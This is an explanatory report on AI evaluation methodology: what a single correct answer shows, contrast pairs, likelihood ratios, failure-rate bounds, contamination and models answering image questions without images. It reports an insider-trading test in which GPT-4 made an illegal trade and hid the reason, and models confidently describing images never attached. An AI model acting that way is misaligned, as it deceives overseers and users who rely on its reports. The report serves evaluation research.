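# Why one correct answer does not show that an AI model tracks what the prompt stands for

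## What a prompt stands for and what tracking means

A prompt is the text given to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which responds with text of its own. Developers and outside evaluators test a model by sending it prompts with known correct answers and grading its responses. They publish large collections of these prompts as benchmarks. The testers are almost always interested in something beyond the particular prompts. A school word problem stands for mathematical reasoning, and a message about chest pain stands for a patient who may be having a heart attack. What a prompt stands for in a test is its target.

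To test a model, an evaluator picks a target, writes a prompt to stand for it, collects an answer, scores it and then makes a claim about the model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks benchmarks down in nearly the same way, into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In its example, GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Any step can go wrong (a faulty grader can mark a good answer as bad, for instance), but this report is about the last one. The claim can be false even when the answer is correct and the score is accurate, because the model may have reached the answer through something in the prompt other than the target.

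### One refund rule, six prompts

In an invented case, an airline gives its assistant a single refund rule, which is to pay if the airline cancelled the flight and otherwise refuse. A tester types "You cancelled my flight, can I get my money back?" and the assistant correctly answers yes. The tester notes that the assistant applies the refund rule.

The target in this test is who cancelled. The wording is everything about the prompt that could change while the target stays the same: the phrasing, the language, the layout, whether the tester demands a one-word reply. Write t for the target and w for the wording. Together they fix a prompt, so the assistant's answer is a function f(t, w). The correct answer depends on the target alone, so call it g(t). The assistant tracks the target if

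f(t, w) = g(t) for nearly all pairs (t, w) in a stated range.

A very small range, with two targets and three wordings, looks like this:

| Target | Plain English | No form of "cancel" | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline cancelled (correct answer: yes) | "You cancelled my flight, can I get my money back?" (tested) | "Your crew never turned up and the plane didn't leave. Can I get my money back?" | "Han cancelado mi vuelo, ¿me devuelven el dinero?" |
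| The passenger cancelled (correct answer: no) | "I cancelled my flight, can I get my money back?" | "I've decided to stay at home, so take me off the flight. Can I get my money back?" | "He cancelado mi vuelo, ¿me devuelven el dinero?" |

The tester has filled one cell of six, and a real range would have far more columns.

Each row shows stability, meaning that the answer stays correct when only the wording changes. The passenger whose crew never turned up is owed a refund just as much as the one who wrote "you cancelled". Each column shows responsiveness, meaning that the answer changes as it should when the target changes, even if the wording barely does. "I cancelled my flight" differs from the tested prompt by one word, but the right answer is now no.

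Tracking needs both. An assistant that says yes to everybody gets the whole top row right and the whole bottom row wrong. An assistant that says yes whenever a message contains the words "you cancelled" gets the first column right but wrongly says no to the passenger with the missing crew. Each assistant is using a shortcut, a rule that gives correct answers on the tested prompts without depending on the target. We cannot tell from a single yes to the first prompt whether an assistant is using one of these shortcuts or following the airline's rule.

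The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it changes the target. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), a study of how models encode meaning, includes a test set built around this problem. In one pair, changing a single word turns "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats" into a different request, "Describe the sleeping behavior of domestic cats". In the Spanish column above, the choice between "Han" and "He" determines who pays. So an evaluator has to judge by meaning which edits belong to the row and which to the column.

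The phrase "nearly all" in the definition allows for occasional mistakes, because most models pick their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. But a model can also get nearly all prompts right by always giving the same answer, if that answer is usually correct. For example, if the airline cancelled in 95 of 100 test prompts, the assistant that always says yes agrees with g on 95 of them. So an evaluator has to check the success rate for each target separately.

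The "stated range" matters because nobody can test every way of asking for a refund. Bean and colleagues describe the items in a benchmark as, in effect, a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Their review of 445 benchmarks found that 12.3% drew their items only from datasets that were easy to get. An assistant might track who cancelled when the prompt is in English but fail when it is in Spanish, so the claim that it tracks the target is neither true nor false until the language is specified.

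Some prompts do not contain the target. "My flight's off, can I get my money back?" leaves open who cancelled the flight, so the assistant should ask or check the booking. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) proposes a useful unit for such cases, the "arrangement", which is the model together with whatever records, tools and checkers are active for the task. On its own, the assistant can track only what the passenger writes. With access to the booking record, it could track who cancelled the flight even when the passenger lies. A tester needs to specify whether the target is the passenger's account or the actual cancellation.

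### Intents, policy boundaries and risk conditions

Most of the tests at issue use one of three kinds of target.

- An intent is what the person writing wants, which the words may express badly or hide.
- A policy boundary is the line between requests that a rule allows and requests that it forbids, as in the refund case.
- A risk condition is a state of affairs in which someone may come to harm and which calls for a different response, such as the early signs of a heart attack.

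The cases differ in who or what determines g. The airline wrote the refund rule, so it can say what the correct answer is. Only the user can finally settle what they meant. In the heart attack case, the correct answer depends on the patient's physical condition, and physicians who read the same message may disagree about what it calls for. If the evaluator gets g wrong, a model that tracks what the prompt stands for will look as if it doesn't.

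### Earlier tests of the two halves

Researchers had tests for both halves of tracking before chatbots were common. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method borrowed from software engineering that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. An evaluator fills in a grid with abilities as rows and types of test as columns. One type, the invariance test, changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, while another, the directional expectation test, makes a change that should shift the answer in a known way.

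"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" reports tests of commercial services that rate the tone of a text, using tweets to airlines. With one service, swapping place names changed the prediction in 20.8% of cases, and adding an insult such as "You are lame" made the rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. These systems are long out of date, but the results still show that tools with excellent scores on the usual benchmarks could fail both kinds of test.

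CheckList's two tests are a little weaker than stability and responsiveness as defined above. An invariance test requires only that the answer stay the same, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes. A directional test requires only that the answer not move in the wrong direction. Neither test therefore needs labelled answers, but passing both does not establish that f(t, w) = g(t). More recently, *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures stability and responsiveness separately in models that match pictures with captions. It reports how far a match score drifts when a caption is paraphrased, and how often the true caption outscores one with the wrong object, colour or number.

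Tests of factual knowledge were slower to require consistent answers across phrasings. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used procedure that credited a model with a fact if it filled in one blank correctly. In the paper's example, a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Under that procedure, the model would count as knowing the capital because it answered one phrasing correctly.

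### Where the idea of tracking comes from

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the word "tracking" familiar in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), where he asked how knowing something differs from happening to be right about it. He kept two ordinary requirements, that the claim is true and that the person believes it, and added two about how things might have gone. If the claim were false, the person would not believe it. If the claim were true, the person would believe it, including in situations slightly different from the actual one. *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), an abridged version of the argument, describes the ideal as "beliefs and facts varying together".

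Nozick's cases fit the refund table well. A driver looks at a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché copies and correctly believes that it is a barn. He would have believed the same thing if it had been a copy, so he fails the first of the added conditions. The assistant that says yes to everybody fails it too. In another case, which Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers report that a dictator has been killed and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. He would have dropped the belief if he had read them, so he fails the second condition. He is right only because he happened to miss the denials, much as an assistant's answer can be correct only because of how the prompt happened to be phrased.

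Becker and Black's *The resilience of sensitivity* traces versions of Nozick's first added condition, which philosophers call sensitivity, to earlier work by Fred Dretske in 1971 and Alvin Goldman in 1976. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. The requirement oddly implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon, since such a victim would also believe he had hands. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) raises the related objection that, on Nozick's account, someone can know "p and q" without knowing q.

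Neither objection affects the use of the idea for testing models, because that use relies only on co-variation, not on the theory of knowledge. We can say that an assistant's answers vary with who cancelled without claiming that it knows or believes anything. Reynolds similarly uses "truth-tracking" for language models in what he calls a modest sense, which he distinguishes from Nozick's conditions. An evaluator can also test co-variation directly, since the range consists of prompts that anyone can type in, whereas Nozick's conditions concern nearby possible worlds, which nobody can visit.

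One objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Saul Kripke, does carry over. Suppose that all the fake barns happen to be green and all the real ones red. The driver's belief that he sees a red barn now passes the sensitivity test, though he doesn't know that colour distinguishes real barns from fake ones. In the same way, if every test message from a passenger who cancelled happens to contain the word "please", an assistant that refuses whenever it sees "please" will look responsive. The definition therefore depends on a well-chosen range. If some feature of the wording always goes along with the target, we cannot tell which of the two the answers follow.

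### What a score can be evidence for

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the idea for attributes such as anxiety, where no single observation settles whether a person has them. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating doesn't need to settle what the test measures. But if the tester says it measures proneness to anxiety, someone could reply that it might measure academic ambition instead. The two explanations predict different results in other situations, such as when the threat is to the student's money, so further studies can decide between them. "The assistant applies the refund rule" and "the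 assistant reacts to the words 'you cancelled'" are rival explanations of the same kind, and the prompt about the missing crew serves as the further study to decide between them.

Testers can often skip it with people. A new clerk at the refund desk who answers the first prompt correctly will probably get the missing crew right too. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant piece of text as a valid or an invalid instance, and only one function is correct. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule out all the wrong functions that people hold. The same questions can rule out a model's wrong functions only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

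In tests, seven models from 2025 or earlier correctly defined concepts such as "slant rhyme" 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of the concept, and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. The rates may differ for current models, but one correct answer still wouldn't show that a model tracks what the prompt stands for.

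Tracking, as defined here, means that the answers co-vary with the target over the range. This behaviour does not establish that the model internally represents who cancelled and uses that representation to answer, though people often take "tracking" to mean this. A lookup table holding the six prompts above and their answers would track the target over those six. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same distinction using tree rings, which co-vary with a tree's age without requiring a cognitive system.

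A model can also carry information that plays no part in its answer. Researchers look for such information with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes did well at reading out properties that the model did not need for its task. So a probe might find "the passenger cancelled" inside the assistant even though its reply depends on some stray word. For this reason, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require that a system both contain the information and use it to perform the task.

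Accounts of validity differ on how much of this a test must show. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden hold that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes the variation in scores. For a model, this is close to the internal claim. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) thinks this standard is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute beyond showing the pattern of behaviour. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, in which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable results.

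The behavioural claim is mostly enough for an airline that wants correct refunds, provided the range it covers resembles what passengers write. The internal claim matters when passengers write something outside that range. We have some reason to expect the right reply to an untested message if the assistant represents who cancelled and uses that to answer, but not if it uses the lookup table.

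## How little one correct answer rules out

A lookup table can give the same replies to every tested prompt as an assistant that applies the airline's rule, and so can many other rules. If a test has ten refund messages and each allows only yes or no as a reply, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible rules for assigning a reply to each message, and exactly one of them gets all ten right. A correct reply to the first message rules out the half that would have answered it wrongly, leaving 512.

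Of the 512 rules that survive the first correct reply, 256 give the right reply to the second message and 256 give the wrong one, the same even split as before the test. Each further correct reply halves the number of surviving rules. After nine, two rules are left, and they give different replies to the tenth message. Counting the surviving rules alone therefore never favours any particular reply to a message that the tester hasn't sent.

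The 1,024 rules are not equally plausible. Most are arbitrary, such as yes to messages one, four and seven and no to the rest. The assistant learned from text in which it usually matters who cancelled, so a tester might reasonably think the airline's rule far likelier than any single rival. That preference comes from the prior, meaning the probabilities the tester assigned before seeing the answer. If tracking was 100 times as probable as some shortcut, and both produce the correct reply to the first message, tracking is still 100 times as probable afterwards. The prior may be good, but it needs its own support, from earlier tests or from knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

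### Bayes' rule at the refund desk

Real assistants make occasional mistakes whatever rule they follow, so we should compare how probable a correct answer is under each rule. Bayes' rule does this with odds:

odds of tracking after the answer = odds before × P(answer if tracking) / P(answer if shortcut).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In this example, the rival is the shortcut "say yes if the word 'cancelled' appears, otherwise say no", and the tester starts out undecided between the two. The probabilities below are invented, but they are what you would expect from two slightly unreliable assistants.

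| Prompt | Correct if tracking | Correct if shortcut | Likelihood ratio | Probability of tracking after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before any test) | | | | 0.50 |
| "You cancelled my flight, can I get my money back?" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| "I cancelled my flight, can I get my money back?" | 0.98 | 0.10 | 9.8 | 0.91 |

The first correct answer raises the tester's confidence that the model tracks the target by about one percentage point. The second prompt forms a contrast pair with the first because its wording is similar but its target, and therefore its correct answer, is different. A model using the shortcut would still answer yes, which is now wrong, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model isn't using it.

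*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures evidence in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On that scale the first prompt yields 0.045 bits and the second 3.3, so the tester would need about 73 independent prompts like the first to learn as much as from the second. The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming, the paper's subject, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both unsafe and safe models, the tester learns nothing when it fails.

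The figure of 0.91 holds only if the two rules in the table are the only candidates. A third possible rule is "say yes if the message begins with the word 'You'", which is right about each of the two prompts with probability 0.95. If all three rules start out equally likely, two correct answers raise the probability of tracking from 0.33 to only 0.49. The message about the missing crew would help, since it contains no form of "cancel" and begins with "Your". If each shortcut is right about that message 10% of the time, a third correct answer raises the probability of tracking to about 0.90. The value of a prompt therefore depends on which rival rules the tester has thought of, and no tester thinks of all of them.

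A single wrong answer isn't decisive either. With the original two rules, the assistant gets "You cancelled my flight" wrong 2% of the time under tracking and 5% of the time under the shortcut. A wrong answer therefore lowers the probability of tracking from 0.50 to 0.29, so the tester should lean towards the shortcut but not be sure of it.

### Bounding the failure rate

Some testers don't care which rule the assistant follows and only want to know how often it fails. Suppose they draw n prompts at random from the stated range and the assistant answers all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, so

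upper limit = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small drug trials in which no patient has had the side effect of interest. They warn against inferring from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

| Correct answers, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
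| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row is correct, though it looks absurd. An assistant that fails on 95% of refund messages still gets one randomly drawn message right one time in twenty, so a single success can't rule out that failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend approximating the upper limit as 3/n when n is above 30. They want surgeons to remember this rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

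The bound leaves out whatever the tester already knew. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object to this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative", by which they mean putting the available information into the prior. An airline that has already tested four similar assistants should probably include those results in its prior. With only one prompt, though, its conclusion will depend almost entirely on that prior, and the airline should say so when it reports the conclusion.

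The bound also applies only to the mix of prompts the tester drew from. If the airline cancelled in 95% of the prompts, the assistant that says yes to everybody has about a one-in-twenty chance of answering all 59 correctly. To get the 5% limit for each target, the tester needs the assistant to correctly answer all of 59 prompts from passengers whose flight the airline cancelled and all of another 59 from passengers who cancelled their own bookings.

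Drawing the prompt at random also matters, because a tester who makes one up tends to choose the plainest, and success on the plainest prompt isn't even fair evidence about the full range of prompts.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

If all n = 59 messages were "You cancelled my flight", 59 correct replies would bound only how often the assistant fails on that message. They would give no evidence about how it handles the missing crew or the Spanish passengers.

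Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by splitting the uncertainty in an average score into two parts. One part comes from which questions the tester happened to pick, and the other from the randomness of the model's answers to each question. With n questions and K runs of each,

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

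More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, more runs can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. With a single question, the first term stays at its full size however many times the model answers it.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information such repeats carry. If n answers from one group have correlation ρ, they carry as much information as n / (1 + ρ(n - 1)) independent answers. With ρ = 0.9, the 59 replies count as about 1.1 prompts, and with ρ = 1 they count as exactly one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the denominator as Kish's design effect and uses the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication" for mistakenly counting repeats as independent observations.

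Repeated runs of one prompt show only what the model usually does with that prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one run of the small model Llama 3.1 8B was already a fair guide to whether it would usually refuse a request. It matched the majority verdict of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95% of the time. Even a much stronger model can be more reliable on a single prompt than across related ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 97.5% over repeats of a question and 92.4% over families of questions. The best way to divide a fixed testing budget between wordings and runs depends on the relative size of Miller's two terms.

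### Why exams work for people

Despite the counting argument, teachers learn a good deal from a student's answer to one well-chosen question, because people hold only a few of the possible wrong rules. Someone who wrongly thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example exposes the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by holding the correct interpretation.

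Suppose that new clerks at the refund desk make only three kinds of mistake: they pay everybody, they pay nobody, or they have the rule backwards. "You cancelled my flight" catches the clerks who pay nobody and those who have the rule backwards. "I cancelled my flight" catches those who pay everybody, so the two prompts together are enough to test a clerk. Trainers don't need to check whether a clerk decides by the first word alone, because no clerk does. An AI assistant might, and it would pass both prompts by paying when the first word is "You" and refusing when it is "I".

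The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend. The model answers every keystone question correctly but still interprets the concept wrongly. This can happen only if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. Whether or not they do, a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same exam. The framework casts doubt on the further inference that the model can do everything else that a person who passed the exam could do.

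In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the rule along with the answer, to check whether they use rules that people don't. They used 480 puzzles. Each shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver works out the change and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that occurred least often, sorted them by the number that encoded each colour, and picked the one with the second-smallest number. This rule fits all the examples and gives the correct output.

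When the models read the puzzles as text, about 27% of the correct outputs from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. I would not rely on the exact size of the difference between models and people, because people saw pictures while the models read number codes, and the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. A stated rule may also differ from whatever produced the output, although the two agreed in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. Still, a teacher would be unlikely to think of testing for a mistake like sorting colours by their code numbers.

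### Explaining a concept and using it

The experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, measured one kind of potemkin, a correct definition followed by incorrect use. It covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions. The models then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, write new examples of it under constraints (such as using dialogue and the word "gravity"), and edit examples so that they fit the concept or no longer did.

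The 40% failure rates for generating and editing are plain error rates, but the published rate for classifying, 0.55, is double the error rate. The researchers doubled it so that guessing on a yes/no classification, which is wrong half the time, would score 1. The models therefore misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The models also differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed at generating 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time.

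When the researchers simulated stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, performance on further questions improved only modestly. In another test, they had models produce an example of a concept and then asked them, in a separate conversation, whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases and o3-mini in fewer than one in fifty. GPT-4o seems to have used different rules for writing examples and for judging them, so describing it as holding one wrong rule may be too simple.

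*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't use, that the experiment had no human comparison group, and that the doubling inflates the numbers. The last objection is fair for classification, but the post also halves the failure rates for generating and editing, making them look like 20% when they were 40%.

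The lack of a human comparison group is a more serious problem. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they did not measure how often people who can recite the definitions make them. Without that number, the experiment can't show that the gap between defining a concept and using it is unique to models. It does show, even without a human baseline, that a correct definition was poor evidence of correct use in these seven models.

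Later work finds similar gaps in other tasks, though none of it repeats the 32-concept test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models infer the rules of a physical world and then rewrite them for practical use. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of five trials because its rewriting dropped or distorted a rule it had already stated correctly. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed earlier, when inferring the rules. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, models from 2026 mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but did not choose it.

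Five trials per model is very few. In the cancer figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap between stating and doing, but it was no better at acting on what it had written. It took some action more readily, often the wrong one, so a small gap can accompany poor decisions.

Whether the failure rates count against "understanding" depends partly on whether explaining a procedure and applying it are one skill. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that they are separate skills, and that language models develop different pathways for each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the result the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes down a correct algorithm and then fails to follow it. An ordinary program can run the algorithm instead, so that the model only needs to be able to explain it.

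The gap between describing a correct strategy and carrying it out varies, however. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models chose positions in a competitive market. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy up to a third of the time but almost never carried one out. In one of five conditions, GPT-5-mini described and carried out correct strategies equally often, 25.9% of the time.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found something similar in stories about people with limited information. Llama 3.1 8B identified what a character believed 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time, when guessing between the two options would have scored 50%. Reminding the model to consider the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. On two other benchmarks the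 gap was much smaller, and for some models it was reversed. The study tested only three models, all small and open.

A reminder can't supply a skill the model lacks entirely, so when a reminder doubles a score, the model in some cases already had most of what it needed and didn't use it. This is a reason not to conclude from one wrong application that a model lacks the concept. Beger and colleagues found the same thing with grids shown as pictures. The model o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of puzzles but produced the right grid in only 29.2%, partly because the models had trouble reading a grid's size from an image.

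It seems best to treat explaining a rule and applying it as separate skills that usually go together in people and do so to varying degrees in models. An evaluator can then measure how closely the two are linked in each model. For the airline, asking the assistant to state the refund rule is just one more prompt. If the assistant states the rule perfectly, the evaluator should record a correct answer about the rule and give no credit for refunds the assistant hasn't been asked to decide.

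### When one answer is enough

The problems so far all come from generalising, but some claims don't require it. One working recipe is enough to show that a model can produce a working recipe for a dangerous chemical at all. Kaur frames this as a choice between "capable" and "incapable under any method of asking". If a procedure would wrongly report a success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds of "capable" by 1/ε. A failed attempt barely changes the odds, because a capable model could easily have failed too.

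Because of the factor 1/ε, a long correct answer is better evidence of ability than a short one. A coin toss gets a yes/no question right half the time, so one correct yes can at most double the odds that the assistant is able to decide refunds. Random guessing almost never produces a correct 200-line program, so a correct program can raise the odds of ability much more. But the model may have seen the program before, in which case the output doesn't show whether it could have written the program itself.

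A single answer can also refute a universal claim. If the vendor says that the assistant never pays a passenger who cancelled, one such payment proves the vendor wrong. The payment doesn't prove that the assistant fails to track what the prompt stands for, because a model that does so can still make occasional mistakes.

An evaluator can check some outputs directly. Suppose a model writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the proof passes, the theorem holds whether the model worked it out, copied the proof or produced it by chance. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, but can do that without knowing anything about the model. Similarly, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them together. In these cases the evaluator doesn't have to infer anything from the model's record, because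 the check works the same way whoever produced the answer.

The airline could do the same by having an employee look up the booking before each payment. It would then have good reason to trust every refund it paid, without knowing whether the assistant tracks who cancelled. But an employee would have to check every refund, and most airlines buy an assistant to avoid that work.

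## Correct answers from memory, without the evidence, or because the model recognises a test

An airline that can't check every refund has to judge from test answers how its assistant will treat other passengers. The shortcut "Say yes if the message begins with 'You'" is invented, but researchers have measured real ones. A model may have seen the question during training, may answer without the evidence the question is about, or may work out what answer the test rewards and give that answer.

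### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, much of it from public web pages. Researchers usually publish a benchmark with its answers so that others can repeat the test, and other people then quote the questions in papers, code repositories and forums. The next time a developer collects web pages, the questions and answers are among them, and the model can learn to follow a question with its published answer. Testers call this contamination. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, consider it inevitable for public benchmarks, which makes each new one out of date by the time the next generation of models appears. They also found that naming a benchmark in the prompt significantly raised models' accuracy, though the name has no bearing on the right answer.

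A tester can look for memorised answers by altering an item so that the old answer becomes wrong. Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) with 40 multiple-choice questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, each with a medical image. To make each contrast pair, they kept the text and options but swapped the image for one that fits a previously wrong option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's barely changed.

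Memory may not explain the whole drop. The new images may be harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 also still gave the answer that matched the new image about half the time. It would help to know how many of the wrong answers were the correct answer for the old image, since a model relying on memory would keep giving that answer.

### A published scenario about insider trading

A famous prompt can also make a model look worse than it usually is. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a Substack post, reports tests with a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in November 2023. In the scenario, an AI assistant has the chance to trade illegally on inside information. In the original experiment, GPT-4 often made the trade and then hid the reason for it. Aithos wrote 200 rewordings that describe the same forbidden act, 50 in each of four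 length classes, and ran every prompt 100 times on each model. For three of the models, the table gives the share of runs in which the model broke the rule.

| Model | Much shorter | Similar length | Published text | Much longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | about 0% | similar to the published text | about 31% | very low |
| Llama 3.3 | close to 0% | lower than the published text, but variable | over 85% | unclear |

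Qwen 3 broke the rule almost a third of the time on the published text, but almost never on the much shorter and much longer versions, which make up half of the rewordings. An evaluator who tried only the published text would therefore overestimate how often the model breaks the rule, while one who tried only a short version would miss the failures.

The post gives conflicting accounts of how often Llama 3.3 commits violations on much longer versions of the prompt. According to a passage about Llama and Qwen together, violations approach zero, but two passages about Llama alone describe high or unstable rates. The higher rates are more likely to be right because the two Llama passages agree, but the post's text gives no figures for them.

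Aithos suspects that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 saw the scenario in training and that this created a blind spot. This could happen, for instance, if the pages that reproduce the scenario also describe GPT-4 making the trade, so that a model learns to continue the story the same way. But Claude Haiku 3 also broke the rule most often on prompts close to the published one, and its training data should predate the scenario, so exposure isn't needed to produce the pattern. Qwen 3 also failed no more often on the published prompt than on rewordings of similar length, whereas you would expect more failures on the published prompt if it were reacting to a memorised text.

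The scenario may have become well known because its length, structure and framing tend to make models break the rule. Aithos offers this explanation for the older models, and I see no reason to limit it to them. A much shorter version may also leave out some of the pressure that makes the trade tempting, which would make it a slightly different test. To settle this, someone would have to train two copies of a model, one with the scenario in its training data and one without.

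### Image questions without the image

A question about a medical image stands for what the image shows, so a model that never receives the image should not be able to answer reliably. Gu and colleagues asked models the same questions with and without the images. GPT-5 scored as follows, with JAMA standing for questions from the Journal of the American Medical Association:

| Questions | Correct with image | Correct without image | Ratio |
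|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% | 1.04 |
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% | 1.20 |
| 175 NEJM questions that require the image | 66.3% | 37.7% | 1.76 |

The ratio is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. If a hospital's software sometimes loses the image before it reaches the model, a correct answer to a JAMA question multiplies the odds that the image arrived by only 1.04. Clinicians agreed that nobody could answer the 175 questions in the last row without the images, but the factor for those is still only 1.76, because GPT-5 gets 37.7% of them right without the images, when guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on these questions without the images, mainly because it often, and sensibly, declined to answer.

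Many of the other questions describe the patient in enough detail to reveal the diagnosis. The 175 questions ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so any clues must come mostly from the answer options. Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell to 20%, which is chance. With the image, its score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, so GPT-5 does use the image when it has one. Without the image, it must have been getting clues from the original wrong options. It may have recognised the set of options from its training data, or the question writers may have chosen wrong options that resemble the right one, making the right one easier to guess.

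Asadi and colleagues found the same problem in newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images. These figures are somewhat inflated because they include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images with up to five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If we subtract from both scores the 20 points that guessing among five options would earn, this falls to 57%.

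The models rarely mentioned that the images were missing. Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about images they had not attached, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. These descriptions read like descriptions of real images, so a tester can't catch the problem by reading the model's explanation. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A tester who wants to know how well a model can answer from the text alone should therefore remove the image without telling the model.

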